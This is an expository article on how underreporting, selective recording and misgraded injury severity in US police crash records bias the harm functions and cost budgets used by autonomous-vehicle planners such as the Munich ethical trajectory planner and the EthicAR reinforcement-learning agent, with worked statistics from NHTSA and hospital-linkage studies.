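# How biases in administrative harm records distort the AI objectives learned from them

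## How a harm record becomes a cost function

An administrative harm record is an entry that an institution makes about a harmful event for its own purposes. When police officers attend a road collision in the United States, they fill in a crash report, which helps to settle who broke which law. When a policyholder asks for money, an insurer opens a claim file and records what it needs to decide whether to pay and how much. Companies that operate driverless cars on American roads must report certain crashes to the federal road safety regulator under an order it issued in 2021. None of these records is made mainly to measure harm, but they include dates, places, circumstances and some indication of how badly people were hurt, and they cover far more events than a research project could.

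A planner or a learning system needs a cost function, a numerical penalty that it keeps as low as it can. If the system can hurt people, part of that penalty has to be a harm function, which predicts how severe the harm will be in a given situation. Developers of self-driving cars cannot measure severity by crashing cars into pedestrians, so they fit the harm function to records of past crashes. Any error in those records then becomes part of the penalty that the system minimises.

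### Injury scales, notation and three kinds of error

US police grade injuries on a five-level scale called KABCO: K for killed, A for a suspected serious injury, B for a suspected minor injury, C for a possible injury and O for no apparent injury. The officer chooses the grade based on what is visible at the scene and what people there report. Trauma researchers use the Abbreviated Injury Scale, on which trained coders score each injury from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal), normally from the diagnoses in medical records. A person's highest score is their MAIS, and MAIS3+ means at least one serious injury, such as a broken thigh bone. KABCO grades and MAIS scores often don't match, and a later section covers how often.

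Let x describe a situation by its speeds, masses, angle of impact and kind of road user. The true expected harm h(x) is the average severity, on a scale from 0 to 1, of the harmful events that occur in situation x. If harm is scored only by whether somebody is seriously injured, h(x) is the probability of a serious injury in a collision of that kind. The reporting probability r(x) is the chance that such an event enters the record. The sensitivity of the severity grade is the share of truly serious injuries that are recorded as serious, and its specificity is the share of other cases that are recorded as not serious. With a sensitivity of 0.8, twenty of every hundred seriously injured people in the record are graded as lightly hurt or unhurt.

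Underreporting means that r(x) is below 1, so some harmful events never enter the record. Severity misclassification means that an event is recorded with the wrong severity grade, because sensitivity or specificity is below 1. Selective recording means that r depends on the people involved, the place, or what the institution happens to be monitoring, as well as on the harm. Two cyclists with the same broken wrist may have very different chances of being recorded if one was hurt on a road that police patrol every night and the other on a farm track. The three errors can occur together, and usually do in police data.

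### From the roadside to a research file

One published line of work shows every step from a police form to a learning system's objective. It starts with the Crash Report Sampling System (CRSS), a dataset that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) compiles every year. According to NHTSA's *Crash Report Sampling System Analytical User's Manual, 2016-2024* (2026), American police report more than six million crashes a year, and the CRSS is a probability sample of them. A crash is eligible only if police completed a report, at least one motor vehicle was travelling on a public road, and the crash caused property damage, injury or death. For 2024, data collectors selected 51,807 reports from 276 police jurisdictions, and coders turned each report into about 120 data elements. The coders add nothing from hospitals or insurers, so each injury grade in the CRSS is the one the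 officer recorded.

NHTSA deliberately oversamples crashes that kill or injure a pedestrian. These make up an estimated 2.3 per cent of all police-reported crashes, but NHTSA aims for 9 per cent of its sample so that analysts have enough of them to study. Analysts can correct for the oversampling with statistical weights because NHTSA set the chance of picking each report. No weight in the file corrects for r(x), which nobody sets.

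NHTSA acknowledges in its manual that police never hear of many crashes, most of which involve minor property damage and no significant injury. It says that limiting the file to police-reported crashes focuses it on those that matter most to highway safety. That is a fair defence of the file for NHTSA's own work, but not necessarily for fitting a harm function.

### From the file to a harm function

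Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) used the CRSS for this purpose in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*. The three researchers, at the Technical University of Munich, wanted a driverless car that spreads risk fairly among road users instead of protecting its own passengers first. Their group had proposed a risk cost function in *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (Geisslinger, Poszler, Betz and colleagues, 2021), and the 2022 preprint presented a working planner based on that idea. The journal version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2023.

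The harm function begins with physics. For a collision between road users A and B, with masses m and speeds v and an angle α between their directions of travel, the effective collision speed of A is

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

The square root is the speed at which the two approach each other. The fraction in front is A's share of the total change in velocity, which follows from conservation of momentum if the two collide and move on together. If a 1.5-tonne car and a 15-tonne lorry meet head-on at 8 metres per second each, they approach each other at 16 metres per second. The car's velocity changes by about 14.5 metres per second and the lorry's by about 1.5.

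Records enter at the next step. Geisslinger and colleagues ran logistic regressions, a standard method for predicting the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, separately for protected road users (people in cars and lorries) and unprotected ones (pedestrians, cyclists). The outcome was a MAIS3+ injury. The result is

H = 1 / (1 + exp(c₀ − c₁ Δv − c_area))

where c₀, c₁ and c_area are coefficients that the regression takes from the crash data, and c_area depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. H is the planner's stand-in for h(x). A later paper that reuses the equation prints values for the coefficients: 4.457 for c₀, 0.177 for c₁, and a c_area of 0.244 for a side impact or −0.431 for a rear one. With speeds in metres per second and no adjustment for area, a Δv of 50 kilometres per hour gives an H of about 0.12. The same Δv gives 0.15 from the side and 0.08 from the rear. In the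 head-on example the people in the car face an H of 0.13 and those in the lorry 0.015, roughly a ninefold difference. H reaches one half at about 90 kilometres per hour. It never quite reaches zero: at a Δv of nothing at all it is still about 0.011, an inaccuracy that Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, acknowledges and considers harmless, since two stationary objects do not collide.

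Geisslinger and colleagues excluded age and gender from the model for ethical reasons, because German and European guidelines forbid a car to weigh people by personal characteristics. The model also omits how many people sit in another vehicle, and where, because the car cannot detect this. These restrictions are sensible, but they do not remove bias from the data, because the coefficients still average over whichever people the police recorded.

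The regression predicts MAIS3+, a medical grade, but the CRSS contains injury grades assigned by police officers, and the preprint by Geisslinger and colleagues does not explain how they converted one to the other. Geisslinger's dissertation describes the severity of accidents in the database as graded on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, gives no conversion from police grades, and refers to a separate work for the details of the regression. The group's public code repository, TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, credits a bachelor's thesis on harm prediction by Tobias Geissenberger among the contributions. A researcher could count every K and A as MAIS3+, or could use a conversion table that assigns each letter a probability of serious injury, and the two choices would produce different coefficients from the same reports. The preprint and the dissertation's section on harm also do not mention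 the sampling weights. Without those weights, a regression on a sample that favours severe crashes would put the whole curve too high.

Geisslinger and colleagues caught one artefact of the data. When they fitted the regression with separate impact areas, a crash into the driver's side came out as more harmful than the same crash into the passenger's side. The driver's seat is always occupied, while the passenger's seat is often empty, so the records contain more injuries from impacts on the driver's side even though cars are no weaker there. A planner using the raw coefficients would have treated the passenger's side of other cars as the better place to hit. The researchers removed the difference by making the impact areas symmetric, so that the model assigns the same harm to mirror-image impacts.

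They could tell because a car is close to symmetrical, which gave them a reason from outside the data to expect equal numbers. Missing crashes and wrong injury grades are harder to detect because there is no similar expectation to compare them with. Nobody knows in advance what the harm curve for cyclists should look like, so a distorted curve looks like a real finding.

### From harm to the cost of a trajectory

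The planner works in short cycles, ten a second. In each cycle it generates many possible trajectories for the next two seconds and works out what each would mean for every road user nearby. For a given trajectory u and road user i, the risk at any moment is the probability p of a collision multiplied by the harm H that the collision would cause. The planner keeps the highest value over the planning period:

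R_i(u) = max over time of p(u) × H(u)

If the chance of a collision is 1 in 100 and H is 0.12, the risk is 0.0012. The planner then combines the risks of all road users into one number, the risk cost:

J_Risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

J_B is the average risk over all road users, so it rewards trajectories that are safer overall. J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users, so it penalises trajectories that concentrate risk on one person. J_M takes the greatest harm that any road user could suffer, however unlikely the collision, and raises it to a power γ of at least 1. J_R discounts the risk to road users who are responsible for the danger, for instance by running a red light. The w's are weights. The planner adds costs for comfort and slow progress to this sum and executes the trajectory with the lowest total. If any trajectories stay below a maximum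 acceptable risk, the planner must choose among those. If none does, it ignores comfort and progress and considers only risk.

An error in H affects each term differently. In the average J_B, the error is multiplied by a collision probability, which is usually tiny. J_M contains no probability to shrink the error, and the exponent γ magnifies it. If γ is 2, an H that is 20 per cent too low makes J_M 36 per cent too low. The rule on acceptable risk adds a threshold, so a modest error can determine whether the car may overtake a cyclist at all.

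Geisslinger and colleagues tested their ethical planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios against a selfish version, which minimises only the car's own risk, and a standard version, which ignores risk. They used equal weights and left out the responsibility term because the simulated traffic did not react to the car. Among the 100 highest risk values in each group, pedestrians and cyclists fared clearly better under the ethical planner than under the selfish one, while the car's own risk was similar. The total harm to third parties in accidents was about the same under both. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents.

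These results show that the planner follows its cost function, but they cannot show whether that function is right, because the harm in them was calculated by the same kind of model that steered the car. If the police file understates injuries to cyclists, the simulation understates them too. Geisslinger and colleagues warn that bias in the modelling "automatically influences ethical decision-making" and ask later developers to account for it.

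### EthicAR: the harm equation as a training signal

Later developers adopted the model. *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) builds a planner on it and focuses on improving the trajectory prediction. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) make the harm equation part of the training signal for EthicAR. The system learns to drive by trial and error in simulation, rather than using a formula to compare trajectories while driving.

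In ordinary reinforcement learning an agent tries out actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually adopts a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns as much reward as possible. EthicAR's reward covers speed, progress and smoothness, with 25 points for reaching the destination and fixed penalties of 10 points for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a separate cost C for each step and a limit η on the total, the cost budget. The agent must find the policy π with the highest expected reward J(π) among those whose expected cost D(π) stays within the budget:

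maximise J(π) subject to D(π) ≤ η, where D(π) = E[Σ γᵗ C(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})]

Here s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later costs less weight. This γ is different from the exponent γ in J_M. For C, Li and Okhrin adopted the H equation and three of the four terms built on it, weighted equally: the average, the equality term and the greatest-harm term.

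A learning algorithm cannot easily handle a hard limit, so Li and Okhrin use a standard device, the Lagrangian multiplier λ, which turns the limit into a price:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0 of J(π) − λ (D(π) − η)

While the policy exceeds the budget, training raises λ, so each unit of cost subtracts more from the agent's score. Once the policy is within budget, λ falls and reward regains influence over the score. The developer therefore does not have to guess how many points of progress a unit of harm is worth, but does have to choose the budget η, which is in the units of H. How much real injury a budget of 0.6 allows depends on how far H is from h(x), and this gap becomes important once an optimiser starts to use up the budget.

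Because most driving is uneventful, the cost signal is almost always close to zero. Li and Okhrin dealt with this by replaying the more surprising moments more often during training, with the emphasis shifting between reward and cost. They trained their agents for 1.5 million steps in the MetaDrive simulator, on 1,300 traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, which were recorded in six American cities. Only the full version of EthicAR settled within a budget of 1.0; versions without the prioritised replay or without a memory of past moments did not do so reliably. They then tested the agents on 75 new scenes. The table gives the average risk to other road users, with its spread.

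| Agent | η = 0.6 | η = 0.75 | η = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm cost | 0.398 ± 0.177 | same | same |
| Harm cost as a fixed penalty in the reward | 0.158 ± 0.135 | same | same |
| EthicAR, cost counts only its own risk | 0.099 ± 0.070 | 0.157 ± 0.131 | 0.119 ± 0.116 |
| EthicAR, cost counts everyone's risk | 0.071 ± 0.074 | 0.088 ± 0.088 | 0.099 ± 0.076 |

The figures for the first two agents do not change because those agents have no budget. With the tightest budget, EthicAR cut the risk to others by about four fifths compared with an agent that has no harm cost. Li and Okhrin write that a smaller budget lowered risk in both versions of EthicAR. The averages support this for the version that counts everyone's risk, although the spread is about as wide as the averages themselves. They do not support it for the selfish version, whose risk to others is highest at the middle budget. Surprisingly,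 the version that counts everyone's risk also exposed its own vehicle to less risk than the selfish version did at the two tighter budgets (0.029 against 0.041 at a budget of 0.6), though not at 1.0.

The risk figures are circular in the same way as the Munich simulations, because Li and Okhrin trained the agent to lower a quantity and then measured that quantity. Some of their evidence avoids this problem, because whether a collision happened does not depend on H. In one scene, a car turns right into the agent's path. The agent without a harm cost hit the car, and so did the version of EthicAR without prioritised replay, while the full version slowed down and gave way although it had the right of way. This is reason to believe that a harm cost of this general shape makes the agent drive more carefully, but there is much less reason to believe that it makes the agent careful in the right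 proportions towards cyclists, car passengers and lorry drivers, since those proportions depend on the coefficients.

Li and Okhrin acknowledge some limits of their work but raise no concern about the harm equation. They assume a perception system that reports all surrounding traffic accurately. They predict the movements only of vehicles; for pedestrians and cyclists they add random noise to the recorded paths, and they leave proper prediction to future work. They treat all road users equally and point out that a developer could give vulnerable ones extra weight. The coefficients c₀, c₁ and c_area come from police reports by way of two rounds of reuse, but the paper lists them in a table of settings, calls them "empirical coefficients" and does not mention the reports. It also prints only one pair of c₀ and c₁, whereas the Munich model has separate values for protected and unprotected people,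 so a reader cannot tell which harm curve the agent used for a pedestrian.

### Which parts rest on records

Only some of these components come from harm records. The coefficients in H do, and they affect everything calculated from H, including the risk values, the terms for average risk, equality and greatest harm, the test for acceptable risk, and the cost that EthicAR must keep within budget. The formula for Δv comes from mechanics. Developers set the collision penalties in EthicAR's reward by hand. The weights on the ethical terms are also a choice, though Geisslinger later tried to derive them from an online survey of 247 people.

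The collision probability p is also calculated without crash reports. In the Munich planner, a neural network trained on how road users move predicts each one's most likely path and a bell-shaped distribution of possible positions around it. The probability p is the share of that distribution that the car's own outline would cover. EthicAR first checks whether the predicted outlines overlap and then converts the distance between them, scaled by the uncertainty, into a probability. Geisslinger notes that part of the Munich planner's distribution extends past the edge of the road, where no car will drive, which makes p too low, and that the model ignores errors in detecting and locating other road users.

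An unreported crash changes the set of collisions used to estimate how often an impact at a given speed causes a serious injury, because the regression includes only crashes that reached the police. It does not change p, the planner's estimate of the probability of a collision, so it does not make the planner underestimate how often collisions happen.

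## How unreported events change the estimated harm

A developer can use crash records to estimate how often crashes happen in a given situation and how badly people get hurt when they do. Underreporting makes the frequency estimate too low because some crashes are missing, and the severity estimate too high because most of the missing crashes are minor.

### Frequency falls while apparent severity rises

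Suppose that police record a share r(x) of the crashes in situation x, whatever the outcome. If the average harm per crash is h(x), the records contain an average of r(x) × h(x) units of harm for every crash that happens. When r(x) is 0.6, the total recorded harm is 60 per cent of the actual total. The average severity of a recorded crash is still h(x), because the missing crashes are as severe on average as the recorded ones.

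In practice, severe crashes are much more likely than other crashes to enter the record. Let r₁ be the probability that a severe crash is reported and r₀ the probability that any other crash is. If 10 of 100 crashes are severe, r₁ is 0.95 and r₀ is 0.50, the record will contain on average 9.5 severe crashes and 45 others, or 54.5 in total. Severe crashes then make up 17.4 per cent of the record, although their true share is 10 per cent. The record omits 45.5 per cent of all crashes but only 5 per cent of severe ones.

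When the crash count and the severe share come from the same file, most of the error cancels, since 54.5 crashes at 17.4 per cent make 9.5 severe ones, close to the true 10. In the Munich planner, only H comes from the crash file, so even if the collision probability p is exactly right, an H that is 74 per cent too high makes the risk 74 per cent too high. H and p also cover different events, because p includes any overlap between the car's outline and another road user, even a touch that nobody would report, while H describes crashes that led to a police report.

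### The shift in a logistic harm function

The Munich harm function is logistic, and for functions of this form the effect of underreporting has an exact expression. With harm scored only as severe or not, suppose that the log-odds of h(x) are a straight-line function of x:

ln[h(x) / (1 − h(x))] = a + b·x

Here a is the intercept and b holds the slopes, one for each feature of the situation. By Bayes' theorem, the share of severe crashes among the recorded ones is

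h_rec(x) = r₁ h(x) / [r₁ h(x) + r₀ (1 − h(x))]

Dividing this by 1 − h_rec(x) cancels the denominator and leaves the true odds multiplied by r₁/r₀. In logarithms:

ln[h_rec(x) / (1 − h_rec(x))] = a + ln(r₁/r₀) + b·x

The slopes do not change, but the intercept rises by the log of the ratio of reporting probabilities. In the example, severe crashes are reported with probability 0.95 and other crashes with probability 0.50, so the ratio is 1.9 and the intercept rises by ln 1.9, or about 0.64. The raw counts give the same ratio, since the true odds of a severe crash are 10 to 90 and the recorded odds are 9.5 to 45, which is 1.9 times as high.

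This result comes from epidemiology. In a case-control study, researchers compare the past exposures of people who have a disease with those of a sample of people who do not. They usually include most of the patients they can find and only a small fraction of the healthy people. *Unconditional Logistic Regression for Large Strata* (Breslow and Day) gives the derivation above, with the inclusion probabilities of patients and healthy people in place of r₁ and r₀. Its simple version assumes that each person enters the study independently, which is not quite true when researchers fix the size of both groups in advance. *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies* (Prentice and Pyke, 1979) showed that ordinary logistic regression still gives valid odds ratios and standard errors when the group sizes are fixed. A police file is closer to the simple version, since nobody fixes the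 number of severe and minor crashes beforehand.

A shifted intercept matters little to epidemiologists because they mostly want to know how much an exposure multiplies the odds of disease. A planner needs the probability itself, because it multiplies that probability by p and compares the result with a limit on acceptable risk. Epidemiologists also often know roughly what fraction of each group they recruited, whereas nobody chose r₁ and r₀ for a police file.

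To see the size of the effect, suppose the coefficients quoted earlier for the Munich equation came from a file with the reporting probabilities in the example. Correcting them would mean adding 0.64 to c₀, which enters the equation with the opposite sign to a.

| Δv (km/h) | H as fitted | H after correction | Fitted H divided by corrected H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.030 | 0.016 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 1.8 |
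| 90 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 1.5 |
| 120 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 1.2 |

The overstatement is nearly the full 1.9 in gentle collisions and fades in violent ones, where a serious injury is likely anyway.

### When the slopes move too

The slopes are correct only if r₁/r₀ is the same in every situation. If it varies, the added term becomes ln[r₁(x)/r₀(x)], which the regression includes in the slopes. Breslow and Day require that inclusion not depend on exposure, though it may depend on disease. This is a little stricter than the algebra requires. If police in a remote county record half the usual share of crashes at every level of severity, the ratio there is unchanged, so the severity slopes remain correct even though the county appears to have half as many crashes as it would with the usual reporting. The slopes become wrong when some feature of the situation changes the reporting rates of minor and severe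 crashes by different factors.

When nobody is seriously hurt, police are probably more likely to hear of a fast crash than a slow one, because the fast crash still wrecks cars and blocks a lane. Suppose the reporting rate for serious-injury crashes, r₁, is 0.95 at every speed, while the rate for other crashes, r₀, rises from 0.3 at a Δv of 5 metres per second to 0.8 at 20. Unequal reporting then adds 1.15 to the log-odds of serious injury at the lower speed and 0.17 at the higher, so if the true slope is 0.177, the fitted slope is about 0.11. With a true intercept of −4.457, cutting Δv from 20 to 5 metres per second reduces the probability of serious injury about tenfold across all crashes, from 0.29 to 0.03, but only about fourfold in the recorded crashes, from 0.32 to 0.08. A planner that relied on these records would underestimate how much braking reduces the risk of serious injury.

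Estimated harm also depends on how reporting varies by type of road user. Suppose police record nearly all serious injuries for every type of road user, but miss half of pedestrians' minor injuries and only a tenth of drivers'. The records then make pedestrians look more fragile relative to drivers than they are, because more of pedestrians' minor injuries are missing. Collisions with pedestrians also look rarer than they are. Underreporting therefore does not always make a harm function undervalue the people whose injuries go unrecorded. If police also miss serious injuries to pedestrians, the exaggerated fragility shrinks and can reverse.

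*Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), a paper on extracting data from police narratives, cites studies from 2008 and 2011 on how underreporting biases the parameters of crash severity models.

### How many American crashes go unrecorded

The main direct evidence for the United States is NHTSA's *National Telephone Survey of Reported and Unreported Motor Vehicle Crashes* (2015). Between December 2009 and May 2010, interviewers called random landline and mobile numbers and screened 32,734 people aged 16 or over for crashes in the previous twelve months, as driver, passenger or pedestrian. Respondents described 2,299 crashes, of which 697 had not been reported to the police and 47 had an unknown reporting status. After weighting the answers to represent the population, NHTSA estimated that 29.3 per cent of crashes go unreported (95 per cent confidence interval 26.7 to 31.9).

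More severe crashes were more likely to be reported, as the worked example assumes. Respondents did not report 35.6 per cent of damage-only crashes, compared with 15.4 per cent of crashes in which they were hurt. Injury crashes therefore made up 31.2 per cent of all crashes but 37.3 per cent of reported ones. Injuries were also milder in unreported crashes, where 32 per cent of the people hurt needed medical treatment, compared with 67 per cent in reported crashes.

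About 49 per cent of injured pedestrians' crashes went unreported, compared with 10 per cent for injured drivers. The pedestrian estimate is based on only 53 people, so its confidence interval runs from 30 to 68 per cent, but even the lower end is well above the figure for drivers. The published results have no separate category for cyclists.

The survey's response rate was only 37 per cent for the screening questions and 15 per cent for households with a crash to describe. Respondents had to remember events up to a year old, and nobody checked their answers against police files. When researchers made that check in a smaller NHTSA survey in 1981, they could find no police report for about half of the crashes that respondents said had been reported. Some of those reports may have existed, because record-keeping was poor at the time, but the result is a reason to treat 29.3 per cent as a low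 estimate of what is missing from police files.

NHTSA's later figures are much higher. In *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)*, Blincoe, Miller and colleagues (2023) estimate that police files are missing more than half of all crashes.

| Type of crash | Not reported to police, telephone survey | Missing from police files, 2019 cost report |
|---|---|---|
| Damage only | 35.6% | 59.7% |
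| Injury | 15.4% | 31.9% |
| All | 29.3% | 53.2% |

Most of the gap arises because the two columns define a reported crash differently. The survey counts a crash as reported if the respondent said somebody had told the police, while the cost report requires it to appear in the police data. A crash can be missing from that data even if the driver called the police, because officers may decide the damage is too slight for a written report.

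For damage-only crashes, Blincoe and colleagues used insurance records, a better source than survey respondents' memories. Insurers had paid claims on far more damaged vehicles than the survey or the police data suggested. The insurance-based total for 2019 is 19.3 million vehicles damaged in crashes without injury, of which police files contain 7.8 million. The injury figure still relies on the survey, combined with health and police data. They multiplied it by 1.51 to allow for injured passengers whom the interviewers had not asked about in detail, and assumed that those passengers had the same mix of injuries as the respondents. The cost report therefore describes crashes in 2019 using reporting rates that date largely from 2010.

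Blincoe and colleagues also break down the missing cases by medical severity. Police files lack 48 per cent of uninjured people in injury crashes, 34 per cent of those with minor injuries (MAIS1), 27 per cent at MAIS2 and 6 per cent at MAIS3. For more severe injuries and deaths, they put the missing share at zero.

These figures give rough values of r₁ and r₀ for MAIS3+, the outcome that the Munich regression predicts. Police files contain about 96 per cent of people who die or suffer a MAIS3+ injury (r₁) and 59 per cent of everybody else in injury crashes (r₀), or 46 per cent if damage-only crashes count as one person per vehicle. The ratio r₁/r₀ is therefore between 1.6 and 2.1, and the intercept shift between 0.48 and 0.73, so the round numbers in the worked example are realistic. These estimates are averages over all speeds, though, and the missing crashes are probably concentrated at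 low speeds, so the ratio at any particular Δv could be quite different.

The estimate for serious injuries is also the least reliable. Only six of the 77 survey respondents hurt in unreported crashes had spent a night in hospital, which is weak evidence that police miss almost no serious injuries. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) summarises some of the studies from other countries that matched police files with hospital records and found large gaps.

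### A newer estimate from the shape of the data

In *Method for recovering data on unreported low-severity crashes*, Morando (2025) tried to estimate the missing crashes without any outside source. Morando, who works for the vehicle safety equipment maker Autoliv, used NHTSA's Crash Investigation Sampling System, in which investigators measure Δv. The method assumes that Δv in all damage-only rear-end crashes follows an exponential distribution, with the gentlest impacts the most common, and that the probability of reporting rises with Δv along an S-shaped logistic curve. Multiplying the two gives the distribution expected in the file, and the researcher adjusts both curves until their product fits the recorded data.

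Morando fitted this model to 572 vehicles from 2022, which represent about 1.2 million after weighting. The fit implied that another 3.8 million vehicles were missing, or about 77 per cent of the total. The fitted reporting probability rises from about 4 per cent at a Δv of 8 kilometres per hour to 50 per cent at 12.2 and about 95 per cent at 16. If reporting of uninjured people increases this sharply, a harm function fitted to the file will understate how steeply harm rises with speed.

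The 77 per cent is probably not a good measure of what police miss, because the database accepts only crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed, so the curve reflects towing as well as reporting. Morando notes that police recorded 2.2 million towed vehicles in 2022. Out of a total of 5.0 million, that leaves 56 per cent missing from police files, close to NHTSA's 60 per cent for damage-only crashes in general.

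The estimate also depends heavily on the exponential assumption, because the file contains few gentle impacts and their number is inferred from that assumption. Morando reports very narrow uncertainty intervals, but the weighting counts 572 vehicles as 1.2 million observations. In a test on 250 simulated crashes, where the model was correct by construction, the estimated number of missing crashes still ranged from 229 to 1,111. Morando asks readers to use the 77 per cent figure cautiously until it has been validated.

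All these percentages depend on what counts as a crash. In the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, which NHTSA discusses alongside its survey, researchers put cameras in the vehicles of 109 drivers in and around Northern Virginia. They observed 82 crashes, of which 67 were unreported. But 49 were trivial contacts, such as running over a kerb or a small animal. If none of those was reported, excluding them lowers the unreported share from 82 per cent to 55 per cent, or 18 of 33 crashes.

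*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares crashes of automated vehicles with those of human drivers. Most contacts after which both vehicles drive away are never recorded, so the paper's coding instructions include the question of whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police.

### Why crashes go unreported

When NHTSA's interviewers asked why a crash had not been reported, 53 per cent of the weighted answers were that the damage was not serious enough and 16 per cent were that the injuries were not. These answers are consistent with recording that depends only on severity, which shifts only the intercept. Other causes of non-reporting depend on where the crash happened or who was in it, so they can change the estimated slopes.

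Blincoe and colleagues list each state's damage threshold for reporting a crash without injuries, which ranges from 300 dollars in Arizona to 3,000 in Hawaii and Vermont. Pennsylvania instead requires a report if a vehicle needed towing. A high threshold removes minor crashes from the file, so the remaining crashes look worse. In a regression that pools all states, any feature more common in high-threshold states will therefore appear to increase severity more than it does. Whether a crash exceeds a dollar threshold also depends on the price of what was hit. A light knock that damages the sensors in a new car's bumper may exceed it, while one that bends a cheap bicycle and leaves the rider unhurt may not.

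Police have some discretion over which crashes they attend. PIARC's *Data Quality and Under-Reporting*, part of a road safety manual from the World Road Association, notes that priorities and workloads keep officers from attending every crash or completing every form. Reporting also varies with location. In the American survey, 40 per cent of unreported damage-only crashes happened in car parks or driveways, compared with 14 per cent of reported ones. The CRSS excludes most of these crashes because it covers only public roads, so it contains little information about the slow manoeuvres a driverless car must make among pedestrians when it parks.

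Few people in the survey said they had left a crash unreported because they feared the consequences. Of the 697 people with an unreported crash, seven gave lack of insurance as the reason, two gave lack of a licence, two gave a suspended licence and one gave fear of arrest. NHTSA doubts these numbers because people are reluctant to admit to an offence over the telephone. It cites research in which about 20 per cent of fatal crashes involved at least one driver without a valid licence. Such drivers have a motive to leave before anyone calls the police, and they are more likely to succeed when nobody is badly hurt.

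Morando observes that after a minor bumper-to-bumper collision, the owners often pay for the repair themselves or ignore the damage. Others tell their insurer but not the police. In the survey, 56 per cent of the crashes not reported to police were reported to insurers, although policyholders also have reasons not to claim. Single-vehicle crashes are especially likely to go unreported. They account for 39 per cent of unreported damage-only crashes but 15 per cent of reported ones, probably because a driver who hits a gatepost has no second driver demanding a report. A harm function fitted to police records will therefore tend to overstate the severity of hitting a fixed object compared with hitting another car.

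Reporting rates in the survey also differed between groups. Among injured pedestrians, 38 per cent of those aged 34 or under said that the crash was reported, against 75 per cent of older ones. The rates were 38 per cent for pedestrians with no education beyond high school and 79 per cent for those with some college. Among people with medical costs from a crash, 72 per cent of Hispanic respondents said it was reported, against 91 per cent of others. The sizes of these gaps are unreliable, because the pedestrian comparisons divide only 53 people into smaller groups, and NHTSA tested many combinations and published only the statistically significant ones. In a harm function without age, such as the Munich one, the fitted curve for pedestrians would give more weight to older people, whose injuries reach the file more often and who tend to be hurt worse by the same impact.

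## How wrong severity grades change the estimated harm

A recorded crash can still distort a harm function if the officer grades the injury wrongly. Developers seldom have another grade to use. Alzaffin, Kaye and colleagues (2023), in *A data fusion approach of police-hospital linked data to examine injury severity*, note that studies of injury severity typically rely on police data and that very few take severity from hospital records.

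### How an officer grades an injury

The officer grading an injury usually has no medical training and has many other things to do at the scene. American states had until April 2019 to adopt a federal definition of an A grade, which means a suspected serious injury. The definition lists signs an officer can look for: a deep cut that exposes tissue or bleeds heavily, a broken or distorted limb, a crush injury, a suspected injury to the skull, chest or abdomen, extensive burns, unconsciousness and paralysis.

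The Abbreviated Injury Scale ranks injuries mainly by their threat to life, so an officer and a trauma coder can grade the same injury differently even when both follow their instructions. A broken leg is an A under the federal definition, but the coder may score it as moderate.

Other disagreements arise because some injuries look worse than they are and others are invisible. Burdett, Li and colleagues (2019) found in *Assessing the Accuracy of “Serious Injury” Reporting* that leg injuries made up 31 per cent of the cases officers in Wisconsin over-graded between 2009 and 2016. Facial injuries, which tend to bleed a lot, made up another 29 per cent. Head and chest injuries made up 65 per cent of the under-graded cases. Blincoe and colleagues point out that a seat belt prevents the obvious wounds of a face hitting the windscreen but can leave bruising across the abdomen that an officer is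 less likely to see.

### What medical records show about the grades

Wisconsin links its crash reports to hospital data, and Burdett and colleagues used about 20,000 linked crashes a year to compare each police grade with the person's MAIS. They counted an A as an overestimate if the MAIS was below 3. They found that 64 per cent of A grades from 2009 to 2016 were overestimates, while earlier research in Wisconsin had found 67 per cent under the old definition of an A. Of the people graded B, C or O, only 3.5 per cent had a serious injury.

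Because that 3.5 per cent is a share of 150,172 people, it amounts to 5,250 serious injuries that officers graded too low. They gave an A to the other 7,672 people who were seriously hurt. Leaving out deaths, sensitivity was therefore 59 per cent, and specificity was 91 per cent. Specificity is probably higher across the whole police file, because the linked data include only people with a hospital or ambulance record, and officers have little reason to give an A to somebody who walks away unhurt. The two kinds of error did not cancel out among the linked cases, where officers gave 21,328 As to a group with 12,922 serious injuries.

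In North Carolina, police grades came close to hospital records on the overall share of pedestrians seriously injured, but were less reliable for individuals. *Law Enforcement-Based Injury Severity Rating for Injured Pedestrians* (Carolina Center for Health Informatics, 2019) linked crash reports and hospital records for 810 pedestrians hurt in 2017, of whom 664 had both a police grade and a MAIS derived from diagnosis codes. Police graded 14 per cent of them K or A, and 12 per cent had a MAIS of 3 or more. Only 46 per cent of pedestrians graded A were admitted to hospital or died there, compared with 13 per cent of those graded B and 5 per cent of those graded C. Because B and C are much larger groups, together they probably contained more of the admissions and deaths than A did. Hospitals also diagnosed a traumatic brain injury in 11 per cent of the pedestrians graded B.

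Brubacher, Chan and Erdelyi (2019), in *Injury severity in police collision reports*, compared police reports on drivers in British Columbia with hospital admissions from 2005 to 2015. Only 56 per cent of the drivers whom police recorded as having a major injury needed admission. Police did not attend every crash that put a driver in hospital, and when they did, they recorded a major injury only 55 per cent of the time.

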